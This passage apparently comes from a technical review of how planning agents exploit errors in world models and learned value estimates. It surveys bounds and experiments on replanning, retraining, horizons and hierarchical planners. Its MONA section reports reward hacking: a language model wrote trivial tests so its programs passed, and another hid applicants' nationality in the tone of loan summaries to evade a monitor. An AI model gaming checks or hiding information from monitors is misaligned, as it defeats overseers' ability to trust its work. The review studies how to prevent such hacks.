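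More frequent replanning therefore also adds risk, because every new search is another chance to find an overrated action. If an agent performs 100 actions and replans after every fifth instead of after each one, it searches 20 times instead of 100. At the same risk per search, the total risk would be about 2%. But each search then commits the agent to five actions, which gives each plan more opportunities to do harm. Frequent replanning is safer overall only if observing the result of each action prevents more harm than the extra searches cause.

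Whether replanning can prevent harm depends on how the harm develops. If a robot gradually loses its balance, an early observation can show that it is leaning, and the next plan can correct it. If it presses a button that sends a payment, it has nothing to observe until the payment has gone. A faster safety mechanism can sometimes intervene during an action. Ibarz and colleagues describe robot arms with a force sensor at the wrist that stops the movement when it detects an impact. This can keep a hard collision from getting worse, but only after the arm has touched the object.

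The 9.5% figure also assumes the errors are independent, which is unlikely when every call uses the same model. Suppose instead that one room in 1,000 contains a kind of glass door that the model treats as open space, and that the planner drives the robot into it at the first opportunity. The average chance that a call starts in such a room is still 0.1%. But 100 calls in one randomly chosen room carry a total risk of only 0.1%, because the robot will almost certainly crash in one of the 1,000 rooms and is safe in the rest.

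This makes accidents rarer in a single room, but a company that puts robots in 1,000 such rooms should still expect about one accident. If someone installs the same kind of door in every room, all the robots will make the same mistake. However correlated the errors are, the chance of at least one accident in 100 calls can't exceed 100 times the average chance per call, or 10% here. Independent errors come close to that limit, which is the worst case for a single run.

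When an agent can undo its mistakes, replanning works best if a second attempt is likely to succeed where the first failed. Correlation between errors makes this less likely, because if the same error affects both attempts, the agent may repeat its failure until it runs out of time.

The chance per call may also change. Engineers might measure 0.1% in ordinary situations, but each action changes the state from which the agent plans next. If the model underestimates the dangers of an unfamiliar area, the planner is more likely to go there, and its later calls will then be riskier than the ones the engineers measured.

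### Retraining on what went wrong

Replanning gives the agent a new starting state, but engineers can also have the agent update its model from the observed result. In the earlier example, the agent moves twice as far as its model predicts, so a one-step planner with a fixed model overshoots forever. If the agent instead fits its predicted step size to what it observes, it doubles the prediction after the first overshoot and reaches the goal with its second action.

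Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out in general what this kind of retraining adds. They first considered a model trained once, on a fixed set of data, and compared the agent's policy with any rival policy. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the agent's extra cost is at most

ε_opt + ½(c_agent + c_rival) γh² ε_model.

Here ε_opt is the planner's shortfall, the amount by which the rival beats the agent's policy under the model. ε_model is the model's average one-step error on the training data, measured as twice the total variation distance, and h is the effective horizon. c_agent is the largest ratio of how often the agent visits a state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the data. If c_agent is 1,000, the agent visits some pair 1,000 times as often as it appears in the data. c_rival is the same ratio for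 the rival.

The term c_agent represents the risk of planning with a fixed model. With an effective horizon of 10, an average error of 0.001, a c_agent of 1,000 and a c_rival of 2, the bound allows an extra loss of about 45, although the agent can lose at most 10. A stronger search reduces ε_opt, but it can also increase c_agent by finding states that the data barely cover. Ross and Bagnell expect this to happen in practice.

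Their alternative repeats a cycle of planning, acting and retraining. In each round, half the new data come from running the current policy in the real system and half from a separate source, such as an expert's demonstrations. They add these data to everything collected so far, fit a new model and plan again. The bound becomes

ε_opt + c_rival γh² (ε_class + ε_regret),

where ε_opt is now an average over the rounds. The term ε_class is the error of the best available type of model on all the collected data, and ε_regret shrinks as the rounds continue. The factor c_agent has disappeared, because the agent's own behaviour is now part of the training data. With the same horizon and a combined error of 0.001, the model's contribution falls from 45 to 0.18.

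Ross and Bagnell compared retraining a model with training it once, using a simulated helicopter with 4 controls and a state described by 21 numbers. For hovering, they collected 100 observed steps per round and tried three sources of separate data. Retraining did better with every source, while training once worked well with only one source in each version of the task. Both methods used formulas that adjusted the controls to the helicopter's current state. Because both therefore had feedback at every step, the advantage of retraining came from improving the model.

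The separate data mattered too. An earlier method that used the expert's flights only in the first round improved at first and then stopped. If nearly all the data come from the agent's own behaviour, the model may fit that behaviour well but never learn enough about a better way to fly.

The guarantee for retraining is limited to the best policy found over all the rounds, or one chosen from them at random, and doesn't cover any particular round. It also depends on using a type of model that can fit the data and on the data being correct, and the Wall data contain mislabelled positions.

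Each round may also reveal only one mistake. Suppose a model overrates 20 unrelated actions, all of them above every good action. The planner chooses the highest-rated one, the agent fails, retraining corrects that prediction, and the planner moves on to the next. In the worst case the agent fails 20 times before it chooses well, though it fails fewer times if correcting one prediction also improves similar ones, as often happens with neural networks. Repeated failures are acceptable when a robot only drops a block each time, but much less so when the robot breaks.

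Ibarz and colleagues list retraining among their practical remedies for exploitation. Robots may need retraining anyway because they wear out. In one of their grasping projects, wear on the robot's fingers reduced performance by 5% after as few as 800 grasps. Feedback can compensate for small changes like this, and retraining can correct larger ones as long as the agent can still operate.

Retraining comes too late when even one failure is unacceptable. Engineers can let the agent make its early mistakes in a simulator, but the model then learns only about errors the simulator can reveal. Ross and Bagnell trained in a simulator, where they could start a new run after each failure. They ended a hovering run whenever the helicopter strayed too far from its position, because someone would have had to recover a real one.

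## Far-sighted scores attached to short rollouts

Most planners that imagine only a few steps still pursue goals much further away. They do this with a terminal score, which rates the last imagined state by estimating the reward that would follow it. Without one, a robot that looks five steps ahead would have no reason to walk towards a cup fifty steps away, because doing so earns no reward within five steps. But the terminal score is usually learned too, so a strong search can exploit its errors as well as the world model's.

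### How much of the forecast comes from the score

A planner of this kind looks for the actions that maximize

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H V̂(s_H).

The first H terms are the imagined rewards. V̂(s_H), the learned value, is a neural network's estimate of the total discounted reward the agent will collect from the last imagined state onwards. Its weight, γ^H, shrinks as the rollout gets longer. At γ = 0.99, the weight is 0.95 for a horizon of 5 steps, 0.37 for 100 steps and less than 0.01 for 500. If the agent earns about the same reward at every step, the weight is also the learned value's share of the forecast. A five-step planner then gets 95% of its forecast from the learned value.

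A fairly small error in the value can therefore decide which plan the optimizer chooses. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1, so no true value exceeds 100. Five imagined rewards add up to at most 4.9. If V̂ overrates one final state by 6 points, the plan that ends there gains 5.7, more than any difference in imagined rewards can offset. In a 100-step plan, the same error adds only 2.2, while the imagined rewards can add up to 63.

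Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, use a bound that separates the two sources of error. If the planner always finds the plan that its model and value rate highest, its loss over a whole run is at most

2(C + γ^H ξ) / (1 − γ^H).

Here ξ is the largest error in the learned value, compared with what the best possible policy would earn, and C collects the effects of the world model's errors. The value's part depends heavily on the horizon:

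| Horizon H | Weight γ^H at γ = 0.99 | Largest loss per point of value error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 198 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 65 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 39 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 1.2 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.01 |

One would expect the model's part to shrink in return when the rollout gets shorter. In this bound it doesn't. Let δ be the model's largest one-step error and h the effective horizon. With rewards between 0 and 1 and learned values between 0 and h,

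C = δ[γ + 2γ² + … + (H−1)γ^(H−1) + Hγ^H h] = γδh²(1 − γ^H).

Dividing by 1 − γ^H removes the horizon from the bound, so the model's part of the loss is at most 2γδh² whether the planner simulates one step or five hundred. The standard simulation lemma gives the same bound for planning over the full effective horizon. The strong guarantee for short horizons covered agents that ignore later rewards. When a planner adds a far-sighted value to a short rollout, a wrong prediction of the next state can make it use the wrong estimate of all later rewards.

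A short horizon still helps if the learned values vary much less than they could. If they span only a tenth of the possible range, the model's part shrinks to a tenth of its size at H = 1, but only to about half at H = 100. Such a narrow range seems realistic for tasks where most mistakes only delay the agent a little, and less realistic where some states are disasters.

### Why learned values come out too high

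An agent usually learns V̂ by bootstrapping. After each step, it moves its estimate for the state it left towards the reward it received plus γ times its estimate for the state it reached. Each state's estimate therefore depends on the estimates for later states. Because the agent also favours the actions that look best, overestimates spread backwards more readily than underestimates.

The planning agent TD-MPC2 can greatly overestimate future returns even though it uses every remedy discussed so far. It plans three steps ahead, tries 512 candidate plans in each of six rounds, replans after every action and keeps retraining on its own experience. It also trains a policy that proposes actions without search, and a value network that estimates the policy's return. Lin and colleagues compared these estimates with the policy's real returns over 100 episodes. The estimates were 15% too high for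 a one-legged hopper whose actions consist of 4 numbers, 231% too high for a trotting dog with 36, and 746% and 2,159% too high for two humanoid tasks with 61.

Lin and colleagues argue that these errors persist because the planner collects the data, while the value network has to evaluate the weaker policy, which would visit different states. In their six-state example, the value network overrates one of the two end states. From one starting state, a planner that looks one step ahead always reaches the good end state, so it never collects the data that would correct the error. From another starting state, the same error leads the planner to the wrong end state. An agent that followed its value estimates without planning would have gone straight to the overrated state and corrected the mistake.

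They also compared one-step and three-step horizons on the humanoid running task. With one step, the value error grew almost linearly over two million training steps, without levelling off. With three steps, the error grew faster at first but then slowed, and the agent reached a higher final return.

A large overestimate does no harm if it is the same for every plan, so better evidence of harm comes from reducing it. Lin and colleagues did this by adding a term to the policy's training that keeps the policy close to actions the planner took, which required changing fewer than ten lines of code. The overestimates shrank on all four tasks. Average return more than doubled on 14 humanoid tasks but rose only slightly on seven other tasks with dogs and smaller humanoids. More accurate value estimates may not explain the whole gain, because the change also improves the policy, which supplies some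 of the planner's candidate plans.

Learned values can also be too low. Spieler and Behnke took a value network from a version of TD-MPC2 trained without planning and used it to score a much stronger agent's actions on a dog-running task. The scores were far too low and nearly the same for every episode. Scores from a network trained with planning were also too low, but by much less. Some of the shortfall is not an error, because each network estimates the reward its own weaker policy would go on to collect, but low scores can still make the planner pass over good plans.

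### Values that training never corrects

A perfect world model doesn't solve this problem, and can even expose it. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings and never act in the real environment during training. As in MBPO, the agents train their policy and value estimates on short imagined rollouts that start from recorded states.

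Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true simulator, which makes no errors, and changed nothing else. They tested a leading method on three simulated robots, each with three sets of recordings. A score of 100 means expert performance, and each entry gives the score with the learned model and then with the perfect one:

| Robot | Medium-quality data | Mixed data | Medium and expert data |
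|---|---|---|---|
| Half cheetah | 75 → 72 | 72 → 72 | 108 → 85 |
| Hopper | 107 → 17 | 104 → 72 | 113 → 6 |
| Walker | 88 → 7 | 90 → 8 | 115 → 8 |

The agent collapsed in five of the nine cases. It mostly avoided collapse on the half cheetah, so the paper's claim that existing methods "completely fail" is too strong for that robot.

The cause lies in states that an agent can reach only on the last step of a rollout, which Sims and colleagues call edge-of-reach states. The value of such a state feeds into the estimate for the state before it, but no rollout continues from there, so training never corrects that value. If the network happens to give it 1,000, the state before it gets about 990 and the one before that about 980, so the policy learns to head for the edge-of-reach state.

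Model exploitation can't explain the collapse, because the model had no errors to exploit. The imagined rewards also stayed below 10, but the values the network learned would have required rewards of around 100 million.

A simpler experiment isolated the cause. An agent learned to move a point around a plane, training on perfect rollouts of 10 steps instead of the full 30. It improved for the first 25 rounds of training, then began to aim for places it had never tried. After about 160 rounds, it reached edge-of-reach states, its values grew without limit, and it completely ignored the reward. When Sims and colleagues supplied the correct values for those states, which made up only 0.4% of the states that came up in training, the agent learned the task.

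The earlier methods had worked with learned models because they subtract a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. The model tends to be uncertain far from the recordings, where edge-of-reach states also lie, so the penalty discouraged the agent from going to those states. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalty disappears. Sims and colleagues propose training several value networks and always using the lowest estimate. With the perfect model, this scored between 76 and 109 in all nine cases.

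These failures happened during training, not during a planner's search for an action. But a planner that uses such a value as its terminal score inherits its errors, and the search may lead to the states where those errors are largest. An agent that keeps acting in the real world can visit overrated states and correct its estimates of them, although TD-MPC2 shows that it may not do so.

### Letting the rollouts run longer

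Short rollouts may depend too much on the learned value, and longer ones should depend on it less. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* tested this with NEUBAY, a method that also learns from fixed recordings but doesn't penalize uncertainty. It trains 100 world models and picks one for each rollout. The rollout continues until the models disagree about the next state by more than a set threshold. The highest threshold setting is the models' largest disagreement on the recorded data.

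At that setting, a quarter of the rollouts typically ran for at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. With γ = 0.99, the weight on the learned value is 0.53 after 64 steps and 0.006 after 512. Lower thresholds cut the rollouts shorter, and the average score over 12 walking and running tasks fell:

| Threshold, as a share of recorded steps with less disagreement | Average score |
|---|---|
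| 100% | 80.1 |
| 99.9% | 69.6 |
| 99% | 45.1 |
| 90% | 22.5 |

At the 90% setting, scores on 16 sets of recordings were close to zero. The learned values there were far higher than the returns the agents earned, so these agents failed in much the same way as those Sims and colleagues studied.

Long rollouts worked only because the researchers also kept the model's errors under control, a condition that many world models would not meet. They did this partly by rescaling the model's internal features at every step, which limits how far a single prediction can move the state. Without the rescaling, the predicted states in one task started to diverge after about 10 steps.

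The result also doesn't show that long rollouts are better overall. The best method that penalizes uncertainty averaged 83.6 on the same 12 tasks, slightly above NEUBAY's 80.1. On a set of maze tasks, where contacts and rare rewards make modelling difficult, NEUBAY averaged 28.8, while the best competing world-model method averaged 64.9. Short rollouts fail badly when nothing restrains the learned value, but engineers can restrain it directly instead of lengthening the rollout.

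### When the score is the distance to a picture

Some planners, including those in RoboJEPA and *V-JEPA 2*, use only the terminal score, the feature distance to a goal image. This works if feature distance rises with the real distance to the goal.

Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, checked this for a LeWM world model on TwoRoom, the task with two rooms joined by a door. CEM searched five predictions ahead, which cover 25 steps in the environment. The agent reached 94% of goals 25 steps away in the recordings, but only 26% of those 100 steps away.

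The model's predictions seemed good enough for the longer task. After 75 steps, three times as far as the planner looks, the imagined state was still only 19% as wrong as a forecast that nothing would move. The score was the problem. Singh compared feature distance with real distance for 7,140 pairs of positions:

| Real distance, in arena units | Average feature distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
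| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

Beyond about 80 units from the goal, the score hardly changes, and beyond about 120 it starts to fall. An agent that far away can therefore improve its score by moving further from the goal. Consistent with this, the agent ended further from the goal than it began in 26 of its 37 failures on distant goals. More search or replanning wouldn't help, because each new plan uses the same misleading score.

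Singh then replaced only the score and kept the same world model. A simple linear formula could recover the agent's position almost exactly from the model's features. Scoring plans by the distance between positions raised success on distant goals from 26% to 88%. Scoring them with a small network that estimates the number of steps between two images raised it to 98% (49 of 50 episodes), the same rate as for near goals.

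The network predicted spatial distance less accurately than the linear formula but worked better for planning, because it had learned about the wall. For pairs of positions the same distance apart, the network's cost was 24% higher when the wall lay between them, while the cost from the original feature distance was about 4% lower.

A better score can also introduce new errors. On the model that LeWM's original developers released, the linear formula raised success on distant goals from 14% to 70%, but the learned network raised it only to 34%. Singh had first trained the network on features of real images, while the planner applies it to imagined ones. With this less accurate model, the network's average error rose from 10.4 to 18.0 steps when it judged imagined states. Training it on imagined states as well cut the error to 8.2 steps, and the 34% was measured after this extra training.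 The network may still have lagged because the extra training used recorded actions, whereas a planner looks for actions that the network overrates.

Singh tested four models in one environment, with a single training run for each, so the result may not carry over to other tasks. Models with a more reliable feature distance always succeeded more often on distant goals. Singh also writes that success ran opposite to prediction accuracy, but the figures don't fully support this, since the most accurate model reached 26% of distant goals, a less accurate one 14% and the least accurate 80%. On the Metaworld robot-arm tasks, Jia and colleagues found the reverse problem, in which the distance score worked well on real outcomes but poor predictions hurt planning.

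### Replacing outcomes with approval

Even a perfectly accurate value function can lead a one-step planner to exploit a loophole in the reward. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode as soon as it detects a box going in. The designers want one box in the hole, but if the robot first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can then push two boxes in and earn 2 points. Blocking the camera earns nothing by itself, but an accurate value function still rates the blocked state highly because the value includes the points the robot can earn afterwards. A planner that looks only one step ahead will therefore block the camera.

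Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way of training agents that removes this incentive. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action a that maximizes its reward now plus the rewards it can expect later. MONA trains it to maximize

r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a),

where r^I is the immediate reward for the action and r^A is an overseer's judgement of how much the action helps with what comes later. The agent's own later rewards do not appear. The foresight comes from the overseer, who has to judge the action without seeing how it eventually turned out.

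In the camera example, the agent gets credit for blocking the camera only if the overseer thinks this is a good step towards the goal. The overseer doesn't need to know about the loophole, because a person with no reason to want the camera blocked won't approve of blocking it.

Farquhar and colleagues call a strategy like this a multi-step reward hack, meaning that it earns a high reward in a way the designers would not want and needs at least two steps that work only in combination. They prove, for a simplified diagram of the agent's choices, that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence states or rewards after the current step, while an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all of them.

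MONA can also be applied to M steps at once, so that the agent maximizes its rewards over those steps plus the overseer's approval of where it ends up. A short-horizon planner has the same objective, except that it uses a learned value instead of approval. However, MONA as tested has no world model, and its search takes place during training.

### Three tests of MONA

The camera example, one of three experiments, takes place on a small grid where each step subtracts 0.01 points. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports rates from the MONA team's released results for agents with a neural-network policy. With ordinary training, the agent exploited the loophole in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it never exploited the loophole and behaved as intended in 99.9%. In a version that used exact calculation instead of a neural network, Farquhar and colleagues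 found that the exploitation returned as they lengthened the agent's optimization horizon. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons it still behaved well without exploiting the loophole.

In the second experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote programs in two steps. It first turned a task description into ten test cases, earning up to 1 point if they were valid and correct. It then wrote a program, earning up to 1 point for passing its own tests. It got no reward for tests that covered the whole problem. Farquhar and colleagues used the same rewards for ordinary training and MONA. The only difference was that in ordinary training the reward for the program also reinforced the choice of tests. Over ten training runs, the ordinarily trained model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as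 tests that all had the same answer, and then programs that did little more than pass them. It earned more reward than the MONA model but did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

In the third experiment, the same language model reviews invented loan applications. It first summarizes an application without the applicant's nationality, then decides from the summary alone. The applications are constructed so that cash flow gives the right decision 70% of the time and nationality gives it 100% of the time. A monitor penalizes any summary that hints at nationality. The ordinarily trained model made nearly perfect decisions, and the monitor's penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1. The model had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. For example, it described a Welsh teacher's finances in favourable terms and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. When the researchers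 swapped the nationalities, the model's score dropped sharply. The MONA model's score stayed at about 70%, the best possible without nationality, and swapping the nationalities made no difference.

These tasks contain a deliberate loophole, and the two with language models have only two steps. They show that the method can work as described, but not how often such loopholes occur in ordinary use.

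Another test on the loan task shows that the multi-step hack returns when approval depends on outcomes. In this test, approval for a summary depended on whether a fixed copy of the model made the right loan decision using it. The agent still optimized one step at a time, but it went back to hiding nationality in the summary because that led the copy to better decisions. Approval based on outcomes works like a learned value, which matters for the planners described above because their value networks are designed to learn from outcomes.

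Having people approve every step is expensive, so engineers would probably train a model to predict their approval. Heath tried this in the camera task. The best agent never exploited the loophole but behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the test doesn't show whether learned approval would stay safe under stronger optimization.

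### Hacks within a single step

MONA does not protect against an action that earns undeserved approval by itself, as Farquhar and colleagues state. In the programming task, some agents wrote a program that recognized each test case and returned the expected answer from a list. This takes only one step because the tests are already there. The agents didn't settle on this strategy because such programs are long and the reward slightly penalized length. Another example is a chatbot that tells users what they want to hear.

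In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue that turning multi-step hacks into single-step ones is still progress. A single action gives the agent fewer ways to mislead the overseer, can't first lead the overseer into unfamiliar territory, and usually has less effect on the world. They advise making steps small enough that none can do unacceptable harm. The argument is convincing for a click or a small movement. It gets weaker as steps grow, and it barely addresses how hard the agent searches within a step. If a program picks the highest-rated of thousands of candidate texts, the approval model is under the same pressure as the reward models that Gao and colleagues studied.

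A commenter on the post raised this worry about an agent that uses a computer, asking whether it would learn actions that impress its judges but achieve nothing. Someone replied that mistakes in approval tend to get corrected at the next step. If the overseer wrongly approves a click on a restaurant's menu when the task is to book a table, it can then approve going back and clicking the booking link. They also suggested showing the overseer the immediate result of each action. This is a good answer, but only for mistakes the agent can undo. Another commenter argued that it is easier to fool someone about the final result of several weeks' work than about one step, so approving single steps would still be better than judging outcomes.

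Others asked why the overseer shouldn't choose the actions itself. The response was that judging an action is often easier than coming up with it, and that MONA improved the agents' true performance in both language-model tasks. The programming result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers had instructed the model to program badly at the start so that it had room to improve.

Farquhar and colleagues also concede that the method gives no guarantee. Each step toward a serious multi-step hack might look good to the overseer. An agent might also have picked up goals that its training didn't reward, and choose an action now that commits it to a harmful course later. MONA agents will miss good strategies that no overseer would recognize as good in advance. For this reason, the paper presents the method as preparation for much more capable systems and doesn't recommend it for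 current ones.

If a world-model planner used approval as its terminal score, world-model errors would again be a problem, because the overseer, or a model trained to imitate one, would be judging a predicted next state. In the travel-booking example, even a careful overseer would approve the click on "Continue", because the world model wrongly predicts that it will lead to a review page.

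## What long-horizon planning ability is given up

A short horizon reduces risk partly by reducing what the agent can do. The size of this loss matters because if the agent loses too much ability, engineers will lengthen the horizon again or add something else that plans far ahead.

### A goal behind a wall

A robot moves on a floor divided into squares one metre wide. It can move one square north, south, east or west, or stand still. Its goal is two squares to the east, but a wall fills the column in between, and the only opening is three squares to the north. The robot has to go three squares north, two east through the opening and three south. Its planner scores each plan by the straight-line distance from the plan's predicted final square to the goal.

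| Moves along the route | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the goal, in metres | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

With a horizon of up to five steps, the best plan is to stand still, two metres from the goal. The detour ties with standing still at six steps and scores higher only at seven. Replanning doesn't help, because the robot hasn't moved and the planner faces the same problem again. A better model or a stronger search doesn't help either, since standing still is the best five-step plan by this score.

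Many ordinary tasks have the same structure. A robot arm putting a cup in a bowl may first have to move away from its position in the goal photograph to grasp the cup. Roboticists call a task greedy if the agent can solve it by always moving closer to the goal, and non-greedy otherwise.

### The most a short horizon can cost

Suppose the planner has an exact model, adds up the first H rewards and ignores everything after them. As before, each reward lies between 0 and 1 and h is the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). The limit on the agent's loss takes three steps to derive:

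1. The ignored rewards are worth at most γ^H + γ^(H+1) + … = γ^H h. The best possible value therefore exceeds the best H-step total by at most γ^H h.
2. An agent that carries out the best H-step plan earns that total. Later rewards can only add to it, because none is negative.
3. Replanning after every action doesn't lower this amount. The agent can always follow the rest of its old plan and add one more step, so a new plan promises at least as much as the rest of the old one.

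The loss is therefore at most

γ^H h.

With γ = 0.99, the agent can earn at most 100. A planner with a five-step horizon can lose up to 95 of that, and one with a hundred-step horizon can lose up to 37. A planner has to look 459 steps ahead to guarantee a loss below 1.

The wall example can reach this limit exactly. Suppose the robot earns 1 for every step that it begins in the goal square. It needs eight moves to get there, so every plan scores zero if the planner counts only the first eight rewards. The robot may then stand still forever and lose about 92, the value the formula gives for H = 8.

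This limit falls as the horizon grows, while the simulation lemma's limit on the damage from model errors rises. Both are worst-case limits, so an agent that is rewarded for each bit of progress may lose very little by planning only a few steps ahead.

### How far ahead current models can guide a planner

Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, measured the loss on simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. They trained world models on top of five frozen image and video encoders and planned with CEM. Each control step covers two actions, each with four numbers.

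Alrasheed and colleagues first tested how well the models rank plans, without controlling a robot. Starting from a moment in an expert's demonstration, the model predicted the outcomes of the expert's next five steps and of 100 random alternatives. It scored each sequence by how close the predicted outcome came to an image from later in the demonstration. The researchers define the plannable range as the distance to the furthest tested image for which, on average, at most 10% of the random sequences scored better than the expert's.

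This range was five to ten steps, depending on the encoder, while the expert needed 16 to 53 steps to finish a task. With the best encoder overall and an image 20 steps ahead, about a third of the random sequences scored better than the expert's. For closing a drawer, about three quarters did, so the score usually ranked the wrong actions higher. On recordings from a real robot, the range was at most five recorded frames.

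Better models hardly helped. A predictor 81 times larger was more accurate but had the same range, and training on longer rollouts extended the range only from five steps to ten. When the model instead predicted all 20 steps, the expert's sequence scored better than all 100 random ones every time. Random sequences are easy to beat, though. When the alternatives were slightly altered copies of the expert's actions, a quarter of them scored better than the original. A strong search is more likely than a weak one to try such alternatives.

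Alrasheed and colleagues then replaced the world model with the simulator itself, which predicts every outcome exactly, and scored plans by the true distance of the hand and the object from the target. The planner still looked five steps ahead. It succeeded in 92% of episodes when targets were five steps away and in 41% when they were 20 steps away. With the learned model, it had succeeded in 40% of episodes at 20 steps, so removing all prediction errors made almost no difference at that distance.

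The loss varied widely between tasks. On eight of the sixteen, the simulator planner succeeded in only 3.8% of episodes with targets 20 steps away. The learned model did better, at 17%, presumably because it measured distance differently. Rolling out all 20 steps, with fewer candidates to keep total computation the same, raised success to 46% for the simulator and 29% for the learned model. The learned model's gain was less than a third of the simulator's.

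The main comparison used the learned model on all sixteen tasks, with 20 episodes of each:

| Rollout | New observations | Target | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | None after the first | Finished scene | 23% |
| 30 steps | None after the first | Finished scene | 36% |
| 5 steps | After every step | Finished scene | 30% |
| 30 steps, same computation | After every step | Finished scene | 47% |
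| 30 steps, six times the computation | After every step | Finished scene | 52% |
| 5 steps | After every step | Expert subgoal 5 steps ahead | 76% |

Replanning from real observations added only 7 percentage points with five-step rollouts, because it corrects the starting point without changing what the planner can reach. It added 16 points with thirty-step rollouts. Nearby subgoals helped most. On four tasks similar to the training tasks, a planner with subgoals succeeded more than 90% of the time even when it went ten control steps without a new observation.

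The gain from subgoals is partly artificial, because the subgoals came from an expert's run of the same episode. An engineer who had such a recording could often replay the expert's actions instead of planning. The world model did contribute, though, since an untrained model with the same subgoals succeeded in only 0.8% of episodes in an earlier comparison on four tasks.

These figures also come from weak searches. A 30-step plan here has 240 numbers, and the planner that reached 47% tried only 17 plans in each of three rounds. Even the planner that reached 52% tried only 300 plans per decision, compared with 8,000 candidates for a single action in *V-JEPA 2*. The results show that long rollouts are useful under light optimization pressure, but not whether the benefit would survive a search strong enough to find the model's worst errors over 30 steps.

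There are signs that longer rollouts aren't always better. Thirty-step rollouts without new observations cut success at closing a door from 85% to 35%. When the goal image came from another run, with objects possibly in different places, longer rollouts helped on seven tasks and hurt on five. Making the search ten times larger didn't help on three tasks that the planner never solved, with no successes in 60 episodes before or after. We would expect this from the wall example if the planner's score is at fault.

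### One-step planning on a real robot

With help, the robot planner V-JEPA 2-AC could complete tasks while planning only one step ahead. *V-JEPA 2* reports that one step was enough because the tasks were "relatively greedy", and that longer horizons also worked reasonably well but took more time.

With this planner, robot arms in two laboratories picked up a cup and put it somewhere else in 80% of trials, and a box in 65%. The researchers gave the planner two photographs as intermediate goals, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The planner pursued the first for four steps, the second for ten and the final goal for four. The people who chose the photographs and the timetable had therefore done the long-range planning, so the results do not show that one-step planning can handle a detour on its own. *V-JEPA 2* acknowledges that picking and placing without such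 photographs requires a longer horizon.

### Planners that generate their own subgoals

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) tested an ordinary planner given only a photograph of the finished scene. The planner looked six steps ahead and tried 36,000 plans per decision, but it failed in all 50 trials with a cup and all 50 with a box. When the researchers added one photograph of the grasp, the same planner with the same world model succeeded in 80% of trials with each object. So the model could predict the necessary movements, but the planner had lacked a nearby target.

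The paper's hierarchical planner produces that target itself, in four stages:

1. A neural network learns to compress a stretch of ordinary actions into four numbers, called a macro-action.
2. A second world model learns to predict the scene at the end of a whole macro-action in one prediction.
3. An upper-level planner uses CEM to find the two macro-actions whose predicted result comes closest to the final goal.
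4. The predicted scene after the first macro-action becomes the subgoal for a lower-level planner, which looks two ordinary steps ahead.

Both levels replan after every step. This raised success from zero to 70% with the cup and 60% with the box, close to the 80% reached with manual subgoals. On drawer tasks, success rose from 30% to 70%.

*PILOT* (Liu, Cui and Desingh, 2026) takes its subgoals from a video generator. Given a camera image and an instruction such as "pick up the cup and place it into the bowl", the generator produces a short video of the task, and the system uses six evenly spaced frames as subgoals. A CEM planner that looks two steps ahead then plans toward each frame in turn. In 80 trials on a real arm, planning directly toward a photograph of the finished scene never succeeded, while planning with the generated subgoals succeeded in 55%. Starting each search from actions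 proposed by a trained policy raised this to 69%, while the policy alone succeeded in 14%.

On the block-pushing task Push-T, subgoals from an expert's run beat generated ones by 30 percentage points on the medium and long tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest that some generated subgoals were unreachable or badly timed. The schedule of subgoals is also fixed, so if the arm misses a grasp, the planner may move on to the next subgoal even though the arm isn't holding the object.

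*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) gives each level of the hierarchy its own features. Each level learns to predict twice as far ahead per step as the one below, and tends to drop details that it can't predict over that time. In AntMaze, the upper levels kept the four-legged robot's position but lost much of its leg movement. A three-level planner succeeded in 73% of episodes, compared with 18% for a single-level planner, and used less computation.

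Part of this gain comes from a better measure of distance. In the lowest level's features, nearly all places away from the goal look equally far from it, but in the higher levels' features the distance rises smoothly along the corridors, so going around a wall counts as progress. To test this separately, Zhang and colleagues used the two-level model's upper features only to score a single-level planner's plans. With this scoring, the planner succeeded in 31% of episodes. Singh also replaced the terminal score to reach distant goals, in the two-room task.

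### Whether the hierarchy brings the risk back

The upper level again searches through long imagined futures, and the search can be strong. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, it tries 45,000 pairs of macro-actions per decision, eleven times as many candidates as the lower level. The upper level's learned model must be wrong about some of these pairs, so the search can pick one whose predicted outcome is better than the real one. But the upper level only sets a subgoal, and the harm from a bad choice depends on how the lower level pursues that subgoal.

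Suppose a glass wall stands between a robot and its goal, and the upper model treats the glass as open space. The upper planner sets a subgoal on the far side. If the lower model correctly predicts that the glass will stop the robot, the lower planner finds no way through, and the robot waits in front of the glass, failing at its task but doing no damage. If the lower model has the same error as the upper one, the robot drives into the glass. Both models in that system use the same encoder and learn from the same recordings, so they may well share some errors.

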